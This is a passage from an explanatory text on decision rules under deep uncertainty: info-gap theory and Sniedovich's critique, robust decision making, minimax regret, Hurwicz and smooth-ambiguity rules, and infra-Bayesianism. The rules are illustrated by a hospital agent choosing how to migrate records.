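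Some requirements come from outside the decision. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, gives the example of a regulator that demands a failure probability below one in a million per year. He also argues that many people who say they are maximizing are actually satisficing. Stockbrokers may advertise that they maximize their clients' wealth, but at the end of the year they boast of beating other brokers, a requirement they can meet without maximizing anything. An AI agent with an open-ended task may have no requirement set from outside, and its designer would have to invent one.

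Satisficing also ignores any value above the requirement. At a requirement of 40, the agent gives up 49 points on average under its own posterior for a guarantee it may not need. In a 2012 paper listed in Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*, Ben-Haim accepts a moral imperative to do one's best, but argues that under uncertainty one should optimize robustness rather than performance. This argument is more persuasive when falling short of the requirement would be disastrous than when it would be mildly disappointing.

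### Room for good surprises

Info-gap theory has a second measure for decision makers who hope to do better than the estimate predicts. The *opportuneness* of an action is the smallest h at which some possibility in U(h) reaches an aspiration w:

β̂(a, w) = min { h ≥ 0 : max V(a, u) ≥ w }, where the maximum is over every u in U(h).

A smaller number is better because a smaller error would then make the good result possible. In the hospital example, the best replacement puts the whole share h on model 1, so "now" could be worth up to 89 + 11h. It could reach 95 if 55 percent of the posterior were wrong and belonged on model 1 instead. "Stages" can never be worth more than 75, so no error in the posterior would let it reach 95.

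Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between actions with similar robustness, or giving up a little robustness for much better prospects. At a requirement of 45, "stages" tolerates 51 percent error and "now" tolerates 49 percent, so an agent that treated this as a tie would migrate now. But the theory has no rule for how much robustness to trade for opportuneness, and Ben-Haim leaves that to the decision maker's attitude to risk. An AI agent's designer would have to fix that attitude in advance.

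### Sniedovich's objection to the estimate

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. His main objection, set out in Sniedovich (2007), *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, has three premises:

- Under severe uncertainty, the estimate is poor and likely to be substantially wrong.
- The theory assigns no likelihoods, so it gives no reason to expect the truth to be near the estimate.
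- The robustness calculation examines only the surroundings of the estimate, and stops at the first failure it meets.

Sniedovich concludes that nobody has reason to believe that an action with high info-gap robustness will do well across the whole range of possibilities.

Suppose the hospital has two repair plans for records with corrupted dates, and guesses that 2 percent of the records are corrupted. Under plan A, staff fix the dates by hand, which works if no more than 6 percent are corrupted. Under plan B, fewer staff can handle up to 5 percent, and an automatic repair starts at 7 percent, so the plan fails only between those figures. Plan A tolerates an error of 4 percentage points in the estimate and plan B tolerates 3, so info-gap theory recommends plan A. If the 2 percent was a wild guess, this is poor advice, because plan A fails whenever more than 6 percent of the records are corrupted,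 while plan B works at almost any level of corruption.

The recommendation would be the same if the hospital knew that no more than 10 percent of the records could be corrupted. Sniedovich proves more generally that enlarging the full range of possibilities doesn't change the robustness of the chosen action, provided the range already extends slightly beyond the largest set in which that action is safe. He takes this as proof that the method ignores how severe the uncertainty is.

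His worked example is an investor who splits a budget between two assets and requires a return of 10 per unit invested. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60 percent in the first asset and tolerates a combined error of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust plan splits the money equally and tolerates a combined error of 14.1. Across pairs of estimates that add up to 30, the most robust share in the first asset ranges from nothing to the full budget. Sniedovich asks why an investor with no confidence in any of these estimates should prefer the plan based on one of them.

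He allows that solid data or long experience may justify an estimate, but says the uncertainty is then no longer severe. This leaves out estimates that carry some information without being reliable. If the hospital's 2 percent came from a small sample, 3 percent would still be more likely than 80 percent, even if nobody could say by how much. But an analyst who relies on this is judging likelihood, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

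Ben-Haim replies that the analyst can use robustness to judge how far to trust a decision. Small robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while large robustness justifies it over a wide range. He says the analyst must judge whether a given robustness is large. This is a reasonable answer for the hospital's posterior, because h can't exceed 1, and at 1 the set contains every distribution over the three models. A robustness of 49 percent therefore covers a substantial part of what is possible. For the switch, robustness is a multiple of a rough error with no known upper limit, so the analyst has much less basis for judging whether twice that error is a lot.

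### Is it maximin under another name?

Ben-Haim's books present info-gap theory as radically different from earlier theories of decision. Sniedovich replies that its robustness model is a case of Wald's maximin. In his proof, the decision maker chooses an action and an h together, and nature then chooses the worst possibility in U(h). The payoff is h if the action still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A maximin player in this game chooses the action info-gap theory recommends and sets h to that action's robustness. Sniedovich (2022) adds in *Review 2-2022* that engineers and mathematicians have used the same measure since the 1960s. They call it the *radius of stability*, meaning how far a system's parameters can move from their expected values before the system becomes unstable.

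Ben-Haim has argued that info-gap theory is not a worst-case analysis because none of its sets is the largest, so a larger h always allows a worse event. Sniedovich answers that some functions, such as sine, have a lowest value even over an unbounded range. In any case, the robustness formula takes a minimum over U(h) at each h, which is a worst case.

To compare the two methods in the hospital example, suppose the designer fixes h instead of stating a requirement, and the agent takes the action with the highest worst-case value. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maximin, with U(h) as the credal set.

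| Share of the posterior that may be wrong | Now | Stages | Leave alone | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62.3 | 55.5 | 40 | Now |
| 50% | 44.5 | 45.4 | 40 | Stages |
| 70% | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40 | Leave alone |

The agent switches from "now" to "stages" at about 48 percent, where both actions guarantee 46.5, and from "stages" to "leave alone" at about 61 percent, where both guarantee 40. The info-gap agent changes its choice at the same values. For every requirement the agent can meet, there is some fixed h at which maximin picks the same action.

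So Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but the two methods need different inputs and can disagree if a designer chooses those inputs separately. An agent with h fixed at 30 percent migrates now, while one with a requirement of 45 migrates in stages. Ben-Haim says that maximin finds how bad the worst case is, while info-gap theory finds how wrong the models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. He recommends maximin when the analyst can identify a meaningful worst case, and info-gap theory when the size of the possible error is unknown. A hospital may well know that it needs 45 without knowing how much of its posterior is wrong. That is a practical reason to prefer info-gap theory, but not evidence that it is a new kind of rule. Sniedovich blames info-gap theory's faults on its reliance on a single estimate, and doesn't object to maximin here.

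### Robustness and the chance of success

The most ambitious defence of the method is that a robust action is often also the one most likely to succeed. If so, an agent could choose the action more likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities. In Ben-Haim's simplest case, one option has a known value. In the hospital, leaving the records alone is worth exactly 40. If the requirement is 40 or less, leaving them alone is sure to succeed. If the requirement is higher, leaving them alone is sure to fail, so migrating is at least as likely to succeed. The agent can therefore make the better choice between leaving the records alone and either kind of migration without a posterior.

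Ben-Haim says that this connection holds in many important situations but not all. It fails in the hospital example when the choice is between two uncertain actions. Suppose the hospital needs a value of at least 62 under whichever model is true. "Stages" meets this requirement under models 1 and 2, which have a combined probability of 0.95, while "now" meets it only under model 1, which has a probability of 0.80. But at that requirement, "now" tolerates 30 percent error in the posterior and "stages" only 17 percent, so the info-gap agent picks "now", even though it is less likely to meet the hospital's need. The calculation applied the requirement to the average across the models, and an action with a high average can still have a substantial chance of falling short.

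Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and investors often behave as if they followed robust strategies, even though competition should weed out those who bet badly. Sniedovich replies that, except in trivial cases, no one can use a theory without likelihoods to work out which action is likely to succeed. He quotes a warning from Ben-Haim's main text that the theory's sets provide no basis for judging likelihood. The two positions are compatible if each proof about the chance of success relies on an added assumption about how the probabilities relate to the sets. An agent would then have to check that its problem satisfies the assumption.

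### What users and reviewers found

Conservation biologists adopted the method early because they often have to make decisions about endangered species with very little data. *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation biology* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed an earlier decision problem, treating both its probabilities and its utilities as uncertain. The ecologist Mark Burgman, who co-wrote the paper, answered Sniedovich in 2008. He argued that a manager eventually has to commit to one plan, such as buying a particular reserve, based on one model. At that point, the manager wants to know how far reality can differ from the model before the plan becomes unacceptable.

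Sniedovich answered in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008) that he knew of no paper in the field that used the method only to check a decision already made. The papers, including some of Burgman's, presented it as a way to find good decisions under severe uncertainty. Burgman's argument does justify using the method only as a check. Even if the estimate is poor, it is useful for a manager to learn that a plan fails if the estimate is off by 2 percent. Burgman and Helen Regan later defended the method in a letter, claiming that it fills a gap in ecological applications. Sniedovich replied in *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014) that older methods had filled any such gap decades before.

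Keith Hayes, a risk researcher at Australia's national science agency who did not help develop info-gap theory, reviewed it in *Uncertainty and Uncertainty Analysis Methods* (2011). He thinks its greatest strength is that it puts uncertainty at the forefront of the choice. But small changes in the initial estimate can change the recommendation, and if two equally credible experts disagree about the estimate, the theory may not identify a best action. If robustness is low at the point where the ranking of two actions reverses, the analyst can at least take that as a warning that nobody knows enough to decide reliably. Hayes adds that analysts who chose the method to avoid specifying probabilities may be disappointed that they still have to say which values are plausible.

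In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) list four concerns about the method: this reliance on plausibility, its sensitivity to the estimate, its local analysis, and arbitrary choices about how to measure error. They advise ecologists not to use it by default.

The choice of how to measure error can change which action the agent picks. Suppose the hospital's agent treats the value of each action as uncertain, and measures error in units of 40 points for "now" and 20 for "stages", because staging is more familiar. If the agent requires a value of at least 60, "now" tolerates an error of 29/40, or 0.73 units, and "stages" tolerates 10.75/20, or 0.54. If someone raises the unit for "now" to 80 because that migration is untried, its robustness falls to 0.36 and the agent picks "stages". With no data on untried migrations, nobody can show that 40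 is a better unit than 80.

Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied the method almost entirely to uncertain parameters and seldom to the structure of their models. The hospital's agent has the same limitation if it considers only errors in its posterior. Even if it replaces the whole posterior, it still assumes that one of its three models is true, so it never considers that the pharmacy's software might depend on the old records. The designer could assign the share h to possibilities outside the three models, but would then have to specify how bad they could be. Without a lower limit on their value, even the smallest share makes every action fail, including "leave alone".

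### What a learning agent would need

Researchers have applied info-gap theory to problems similar to those that learning agents face. Technion's *Ecological and Environmental Economics* lists a 2013 study by Schapaugh and Tyre on Markov decision processes with uncertain parameters in conservation planning. Reinforcement learning also uses Markov decision processes. Engineers have used info-gap robustness to design neural networks that detect mechanical faults unlike those in their training data. In 2023, Ben-Haim and Scott Cogan published an info-gap analysis of what they call a paradox of optimal learning.

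An agent that learned while acting would need a model to serve as its estimate, a measure of error around that model and a requirement. It could update the estimate as data arrived. Its robustness scores would then change, but it still couldn't learn from them how much error to expect. If the hospital's agent became certain that the two systems were compatible, "now" would be worth 100(1 − h) in the worst case. At a requirement of 60, "now" would have a robustness of 40 percent, only slightly higher than the 33 percent it had at the start. That score doesn't show whether the agent's posterior could really be 40 percent wrong after so much evidence. The designer could shrink the unit of error as data accumulate, but would need a statistical reason for how fast to shrink it, and for untried actions there may be no data to provide one.

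Over a long task, the requirement could also lead an agent that has fallen behind to take larger risks, when its designer may most want it to be cautious. Suppose the agent manages two hospitals with unrelated records and needs a total value of 100. If the first hospital yields 60, the agent needs only 40 from the second and leaves its records alone. If the first yields 20, the agent needs 80 from the second, and only a full migration, which is riskier, can deliver that. Giving each hospital its own requirement would avoid this problem, but it would ignore that a good result in one could make up for a poor result in the other.

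An agent that always takes the most robust action will act even when that action tolerates very little error. At a requirement of 88, "now" is the most robust action even though it tolerates an error of only about 1 percent. To prevent this, the designer could also set a minimum robustness and have the agent refuse any action below it. The designer would then have to decide how wrong the posterior might be, which is the judgement info-gap theory was meant to avoid. The designer would also need to give the agent something safe to do when every action falls short of the minimum.

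## How policy analysts choose under deep uncertainty

Governments plan reservoirs, power stations and cuts in carbon emissions decades before they can see the results. Experts disagree about the models, and the people affected disagree about which results matter. Policy analysts have tried all the rules described so far on these problems. But many analysts put less effort into choosing a rule than into finding options good enough that the choice matters less.

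### Robust decision making

The best-known method of this kind is *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A conventional analysis predicts the future and then finds the plan that best suits the prediction. Robust decision making starts with a plan and searches for futures in which it would fail:

1. Analysts meet the parties to the decision and list the possible plans, the uncertain quantities and the results that would count as failure.
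2. They run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. Each combination is one future.
3. A statistical algorithm looks for simple conditions that most of a plan's failures have in common.
4. The analysts revise the plan to cope with those conditions, or add a new plan, and run the model again.

Analysts call the search for conditions under which a plan fails *scenario discovery*. Suppose the hospital's agent simulates a staged migration in 1,000 futures, which differ in how many records contain errors, how busy the network is and how many staff are on duty. The migration fails in 120 of them. An algorithm finds that 100 of these failures occur in the 125 futures with errors in more than 6 percent of records and fewer than four staff on duty. These two conditions together cover 83 percent of the failures, and the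 migration fails in 80 percent of the futures that meet both. How busy the network is makes little difference. The hospital can now bring in more staff for that week and test the new plan on the same futures.

Nobody had to assign probabilities to find those conditions. The hospital needs probabilities only at the end, when it decides whether the conditions are likely enough to justify the cost of extra staff. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is high enough, just as the vendor's and the records staff's different estimates both supported migrating now in the original example.

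The method needs many possible plans to choose from and a simulation that analysts trust. If analysts have good probabilities, averaging is simpler. Analysts also use *robust* in several senses. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines it as giving up a little expected performance for much better performance in the worst cases. Other analysts use it to mean doing nearly as well as the best plan in most futures, or keeping options open.

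### Plans that change course

The revised plan is often an *adaptive plan*, which commits the decision maker only to the first steps and specifies which signals would justify changing course and what to do if they appear. A city might raise its flood walls slightly now, on foundations strong enough for a higher wall, and agree to build higher if the sea rises past a stated level.

Suppose the hospital's agent first runs a pilot by migrating a small batch of records, which loses it 2 points under every model. If there is a hidden fault, the pilot reveals it nine times out of ten, and the agent then keeps the old system. If the pilot reveals no fault, the agent migrates everything.

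| Action | Model 1: compatible | Model 2: minor clashes | Model 3: hidden fault | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate now | 100 | 60 | 0 | 89 | 40 |
| Migrate in stages | 75 | 65 | 20 | 70.75 | 25 |
| Leave alone | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Pilot first | 98 | 58 | 34 | 88.8 | 7 |

Compared with migrating now, the pilot scores 0.2 points lower on average but raises the worst case from 0 to 34. Its largest regret is also far smaller than that of any other action. An agent that averages would still choose "now", and one that uses maximin would still choose "leave alone", but either would lose little by running the pilot instead.

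Almost all of this benefit depends on the signal. If the pilot caught fewer than about 43 percent of faults, its largest regret would exceed that of a staged migration. The choice also changes if a failed migration is worth −1000. The pilot then has the highest average, at 83.8, but the one fault in ten that it misses raises its largest regret to 106, so minimax regret again favors the staged migration.

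Real plans have the same weakness. A review of adaptive planning for water systems by Herman, Quinn and colleagues (2020) lists the choice of which indicators to monitor as an open problem, and finds that uncertainty about both the climate and human behaviour prevents analysts from identifying a single best adaptive policy. An indicator is of little use if it gives warning only after the damage is permanent, as might happen if an ice sheet had already begun to collapse.

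In *Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures*, Marangoni, Lamontagne and colleagues (2021) measured what flexibility adds in climate policy. They used a model of the climate and the economy to search for adaptive strategies that did well on several goals at once, then compared their robustness with that of fixed strategies. The adaptive strategies protected against extreme climate futures. This is a better argument for adaptive plans than the hospital table, where the pilot's accuracy was assumed, but it still relies on a model of what people will learn and when.

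### When different methods agree

If the methods usually recommended the same plan, it would matter little which one a designer used. Several studies have tested whether they do by running more than one method on the same problem.

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compared robust decision making with info-gap theory for choosing a path for greenhouse gas emissions. The model allowed for an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, at an unknown threshold that people could learn about over time. A draft of the study covered four strategies and 2,662 futures, according to Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

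Sniedovich was scathing about the draft. A computer can easily test four strategies in 2,662 futures, so he saw no reason to work outward from a single estimate, as info-gap theory does. He also couldn't check the results, because the draft didn't give the function that scored the strategies. His first complaint is a fair criticism of info-gap theory but doesn't apply to robust decision making, which tests every strategy in every future.

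He also objected to the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options, because Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to choose the most robust one. An AI agent working alone needs a strict ranking, though a government may be content with a method that sets out the trade-offs and leaves the choice to ministers.

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared robust decision making with averaging and the precautionary principle in a simple simulation, and found that all three gave similar results. But *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) found that choices about how to generate plans, sample futures and measure robustness led to substantially different plans for water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. The second paper recommends searching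 for plans by computer instead of starting from a fixed list, and testing rather than assuming which uncertainties matter.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain why measures of robustness can rank the same plans differently. Each measure involves three choices:

- **What to score.** An analyst can use the result itself, the regret, or whether the result meets a requirement.
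- **Which futures to count.** Maximin and minimax regret each use one future per plan, while averaging uses all of them.
- **How to combine the scores.** An analyst can take the mean, for example, or measure how much the scores vary.

One common measure, Starr's domain criterion, is the share of futures in which a plan meets a requirement. In the earlier case where the hospital needed a value of at least 62, "stages" would rank first by this measure, although "now" ranked first under info-gap theory.

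McPhail and colleagues tested their explanation on three problems. The first was the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia, with 72 plans and 125 futures. The second was Lake Como in Italy, with 19 rules for releasing water and 28 climate projections. Giuliani and Castelletti had used this problem earlier to compare decision rules. A full lake helps farmers in summer but increases the risk of floods in the city of Como. The third was the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 adaptive flood-protection plans and 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, the researchers checked whether two measures ranked them in the same order.

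| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: floods | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and equal-weight averaging | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Minimax regret and best case | 92% | 50% | 78% | 96% | 71% |
| Equal-weight averaging and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

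On Lake Como and the Waas, maximin, minimax regret and averaging nearly always agreed. In Adelaide, maximin disagreed with the other two more often than not, while minimax regret mostly agreed with a rule based only on each plan's best future. So a plan's result in its worst future was a poor guide there to its results in other futures. Peakedness, which measures how tightly a plan's results cluster, disagreed with averaging in all three places. This is unsurprising because a plan whose results are all equally bad can score well on it.

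Agreement was highest when the measures combined scores in similar ways and when one plan beat another consistently across the futures. The percentages can be misleading, though, because the 11 Waas plans form only 55 pairs, and two measures that agree on 54 of them can still disagree about which plan is best.

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the decision. A city that must not run out of water should count the futures in which supply meets demand. If it is more worried about paying for a desalination plant it never needs, it should use regret. This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing the city's priorities.

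### Scenario choice as a hidden prior

Planners who use minimax regret still have to decide which scenarios to include, and that decision can affect the result in the same way a prior would, even though planners often say the method spares them from assigning probabilities.

Suppose the hospital must hire temporary staff before the migration and doesn't know how many it will need. Each unnecessary person costs 1 and each missing person costs 9. The analysts consider four scenarios, in which the hospital needs 10, 12, 14 or 20 people. Under minimax regret, the hospital should hire 19, because it would have nine people too many in the lowest scenario and one too few in the highest, a regret of 9 in both. If someone adds a scenario in which the hospital needs 30 people, the answer rises to 28. Adding any number of scenarios between 10 and 20 wouldn't change the original answer.

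Each of these answers implies a prior. Hiring 19 is a best choice on average only if the 20-person scenario has a probability of exactly 0.1. Once the 30-person scenario is added, hiring 28 is a best choice on average only if that scenario has a probability of exactly 0.1. Using minimax regret therefore amounts to assigning a probability of 0.1 to the most demanding scenario on the list, whatever that scenario is.

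Equal-weight averaging can give a different answer if someone splits one scenario into several similar ones, as described earlier. Measures that count the share of futures in which a plan succeeds can be distorted in the same way. Defenders of robust decision making can reply that its simulated futures are meant to find weaknesses, not to forecast. That is true of scenario discovery, but when an analyst reports that a plan "succeeds in 88 percent of futures" and a minister treats the figure as a probability, the minister is using those futures as a forecast.

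Extreme scenarios have had this effect in practice. Every year, Britain's electricity system operator uses minimax regret, which it calls least worst regret, to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* analyses the 2015 recommendation for the winter of 2019–20. The operator put the cost of capacity at £49,000 per megawatt and the cost of unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour. If it had known which scenario would occur, it would have added capacity as long as each extra megawatt prevented more than about 2.9 megawatt-hours of unmet demand.

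The operator had five main scenarios and 14 minor ones, which varied factors such as the severity of the winter. Minimax regret gave an answer of 47.8 gigawatts. The paper shows that two of the minor scenarios alone produce the same answer. The five main scenarios, which represented the operator's central assumptions about the electricity system, could have changed without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. The result also applies beyond the 2015 data. When planners choose one quantity and regret is suitably well behaved, two scenarios are always enough to determine the answer, and when they choose n quantities, n + 1 scenarios are enough.

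The operator still has good reasons to use minimax regret. Its recommendation affects how much money private firms make, so a fixed procedure protects it from accusations of favouritism. Minimax regret also ignores costs that the decision can't change, such as the bill for new pipes if Britain switched to hydrogen for heating. After seeing the analysis, the operator tested its 2017 recommendation against different sets of scenarios, and the recommendation held up. But in 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

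*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proposes a compromise in which planners state only that each extreme scenario is less likely than a related core scenario. They then choose the action with the lowest expected regret under the worst probabilities that fit this statement. In the staffing example, the answer falls only from 28 to 27 if planners say that the 30-person scenario is no more likely than the 20-person one, but it falls to 20 if they say that the 30-person scenario is at most a tenth as likely. So the compromise works well when planners are willing to make fairly definite claims about likelihood, which many of them hoped to avoid.

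### Caution in climate economics

Cai (2025) reviews climate-economy models in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* and writes that maximin is often too conservative and that minimax regret is less so. Heal and Millner (2015) nonetheless defend moving away from expected utility in this field. Some probabilities in climate science rest on much better evidence than others, and Heal and Millner argue for methods that can use them without merging them all into one distribution.

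"Conservative" is ambiguous here because a cautious rule may call for drastic action. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best policy under each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. A policy that maximizes average welfare, with equal weight on every model, does so nearly thirty years later.

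The main reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. Peak warming under the minimax regret policy ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the models, compared with 1.8 to 5°C across all the policies.

However, regret aversion can't fully explain the thirty-year gap. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the lowest *mean* regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. With equal weights and the same available policies and units, minimizing mean regret is the same as maximizing mean welfare. The gap between those two results must therefore come from another difference in the calculations, possibly because the averaging policy could follow any path, while the regret rules had to choose from the list of 100.

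The highest regrets came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. An analyst who removed these models as implausible would probably get a slower policy. The study fixes each policy at the start, so it doesn't show how much a government could save by adjusting its policy as it learns.

Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious harm. Critics object that this can forbid every option, since expensive cuts in emissions could do serious harm too. A regret calculation at least compares the errors of doing too little and doing too much. With these models it strongly favors faster cuts, though different models could reverse that result.

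### What an AI agent can use

An AI agent could borrow much from these methods. It could simulate a plan before carrying it out, describe the conditions under which the plan fails and look for a version that avoids them. It could run a small pilot and decide in advance what result would make it stop. It could apply several decision rules to the same options and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In some ways the agent's task is easier than a government's, because an error in migrating a batch of records can show up within minutes, while it may take decades to learn that a sea wall is too low.

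Simulated futures are less useful if they all come from a model the agent learned itself. Analysts can bring in a rival team's climate model or ask an engineer what their own model leaves out. The hospital's agent could simulate its migration in 10,000 futures, miss the pharmacy's link to the old records in all of them, and become more confident in a plan that is no safer.

In water planning, stakeholders such as the city, the farmers and the regulator argue over what counts as failure, sometimes for years, and can change their minds when they see the trade-offs. An AI agent that makes thousands of choices a day can't hold that discussion for each one. Its designer has to set the requirements and the signals for stopping beforehand, for situations the designer may not have imagined.

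Making frequent decisions creates another difficulty, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* illustrates with two identical, independent projects. Each costs 3 in scenario A, where it is useless, and prevents a loss of 4 in scenario B. A planner who minimizes the worst-case cost and considers each project alone would do it, because the worst cost is 3 with the project and 4 without it. A planner who considers them together would do only one, because the worst cost is then 4, compared with 6 for both and 8 for neither. An agent that meets the projects on different days and applies the same rule to each will do both. Policy analysts usually see all the projects before they choose, but an agent would have to keep track of the combined effect of its past decisions.

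Many organizations may also run copies of the same agent. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warns that widespread use of the same AI tools could make organizations' decisions more alike, and that errors in hard planning problems are difficult to detect. Two water companies with different consultants are unlikely to leave out the same scenario. If a thousand hospitals used the same agent and learned models, a scenario left out of one plan would be left out of all of them, and a pilot that missed a fault in one hospital could miss it in all of them.

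## Rules that mix averaging with the worst case

A hidden fault with a probability of 0.05 barely affects the hospital agent's choice if the agent averages, but determines it if the agent uses maximin. Several rules fall between these extremes. The simplest have a setting that makes the agent more or less cautious. A more ambitious theory from AI research, *infra-Bayesianism*, has the agent average where it has good grounds for probabilities and assume the worst where it has none.

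### Rules with an adjustable level of caution

Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that an agent score each action by a weighted average of its best and worst values. If α is the weight on the worst value, the score is

α × min V(a, m) + (1 − α) × max V(a, m).

With α = 1 this rule is maximin, and with α = 0 the agent considers only the best case. In the hospital example, "now" scores 100 − 100α, "stages" scores 75 − 55α and "leave alone" scores 40. The agent migrates now if α is below about 0.56, migrates in stages if α is between about 0.56 and 0.64, and leaves the records alone if α is higher.

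An averaging agent that considered only models 1 and 3 had the same two thresholds for the probability of a hidden fault. Both kinds of migration do best under model 1 and worst under model 3, so Hurwicz's rule uses neither model 2 nor the posterior, and α takes the place of a prior. A designer who sets α at 0.3 because it sounds moderately cautious has in effect given the hidden fault a probability of 0.3.

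An agent with a credal set can apply the same weighting to each action's lowest and highest expected values. If the probability of a fault is between 0.01 and 0.20 and α is 0.5, the agent chooses as if the probability were 0.105, halfway between the estimates from the vendor and the records staff. The agent has no more evidence for 0.105 than for any other figure in the range, though it may be a reasonable compromise.

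The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, passes an action's value under each world model through a curve φ, then averages the results using the posterior. The action's score is Σ P(m | data) × φ(V(a, m)). If φ is a straight line, the agent makes the same choices as one that averages. If φ flattens as values rise, a loss under one model outweighs an equally large gain under another equally probable model. A common choice is φ(v) = −e^(−θv), where increasing θ makes the agent more cautious and brings its choices closer to those of maximin.

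The curve applies only to differences between models, so the agent treats uncertainty about which model is right differently from chance within a model. Suppose a migration is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the risk of failure is 5 percent. If that risk is pure chance within one well-established model, the agent values the migration at 95. If the agent instead gives 5 percent probability to a model in which a fault makes failure certain, and 95 percent to one in which success is certain, then with θ = 0.05 it values the migration the same as a guaranteed 57.5. An averaging agent would value the migration at 95 in both cases.

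*Conditional value at risk*, which banks use to measure their exposure to large losses, is the average over the worst share of cases. For the hospital's agent, the worst 20 percent of the posterior consists of model 3, with probability 0.05, and model 2, with probability 0.15. The average over that share is (0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 60) / 0.20 = 45 for "now" and (0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 65) / 0.20 = 53.75 for "stages". "Leave alone" is always worth 40, so the agent migrates in stages. If it averages over only the worst 5 percent, which is all model 3, the values are 0, 20 and 40, and it chooses "leave alone", as it would under maximin. If it averages over all 100 percent, it makes the Bayesian choice.

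| Rule and its setting | Migrate now | Migrate in stages | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz: weight on the worst value | Below 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.64 | Above 0.64 |
| Smooth ambiguity: θ | Below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.15 | Above 0.15 |
| Conditional value at risk: share of cases | Above 27% | 9% to 27% | Below 9% |

Conditional value at risk is also a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. With a 20 percent share, the agent scores each action by its lowest expected value across all distributions that give no model more than five times its posterior probability. This limit answers much of Harsanyi's objection to maximin, because a model with a probability of one in a million can never get a weight above five in a million. But how well the limit works depends on the posterior. If the agent started from the vendor's estimate of 0.01, it would give the hidden fault a weight of at most 0.05, a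 quarter of the probability the records staff assign to it.

### Averaging over some doubts and not others

All these rules apply the same level of caution to everything the agent is unsure about. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI theorist, and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism so that an agent could be more cautious about some uncertainties than others. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy said the theory was meant to analyse learning agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. It borrows from imprecise probability, a field that had mostly interested economists and decision theorists.

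A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a credal set, which can specify some features of the world exactly and leave others open. The agent can give probabilities to its hypotheses and average across them, while taking the worst case within each one.

Suppose the hospital's agent has two hypotheses about the vendor's documentation. If the documentation is reliable, the probability of a hidden fault is between 0 and 0.02. If it is worthless, the probability is between 0 and 0.85, because model 2 still has a probability of 0.15. The agent has good grounds, from past dealings with the vendor, for assigning a 10 percent probability to the documentation being worthless.

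| Action | Lowest value if reliable | Lowest value if worthless | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate now | 92 | 9 | 83.7 |
| Migrate in stages | 72.4 | 26.75 | 67.8 |
| Leave alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The agent migrates now. It would migrate in stages if the probability that the documentation is worthless were between about 0.52 and 0.71, and leave the records alone if that probability were higher. A pure worst-case agent would leave the records alone at any probability.

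The weights also prevent hypotheses in which every action turns out badly from determining the agent's choice. The attack that left a maximin agent with no preference among its actions would lower the scores of all actions under this rule without changing their order.

### Why the true model is never on the list

The case for infra-Bayesianism depends on how badly realizability fails, where realizability is the assumption that one of the agent's models describes the world exactly. An agent can use only models simple enough for it to run. Diffractor and Vanessa point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents more complex than it is. No model the agent can run will describe all of that exactly. They propose that the agent learn properties of the world instead. In their example, an agent watching a sequence of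 bits might learn that every other bit is 0 without modeling the rest.

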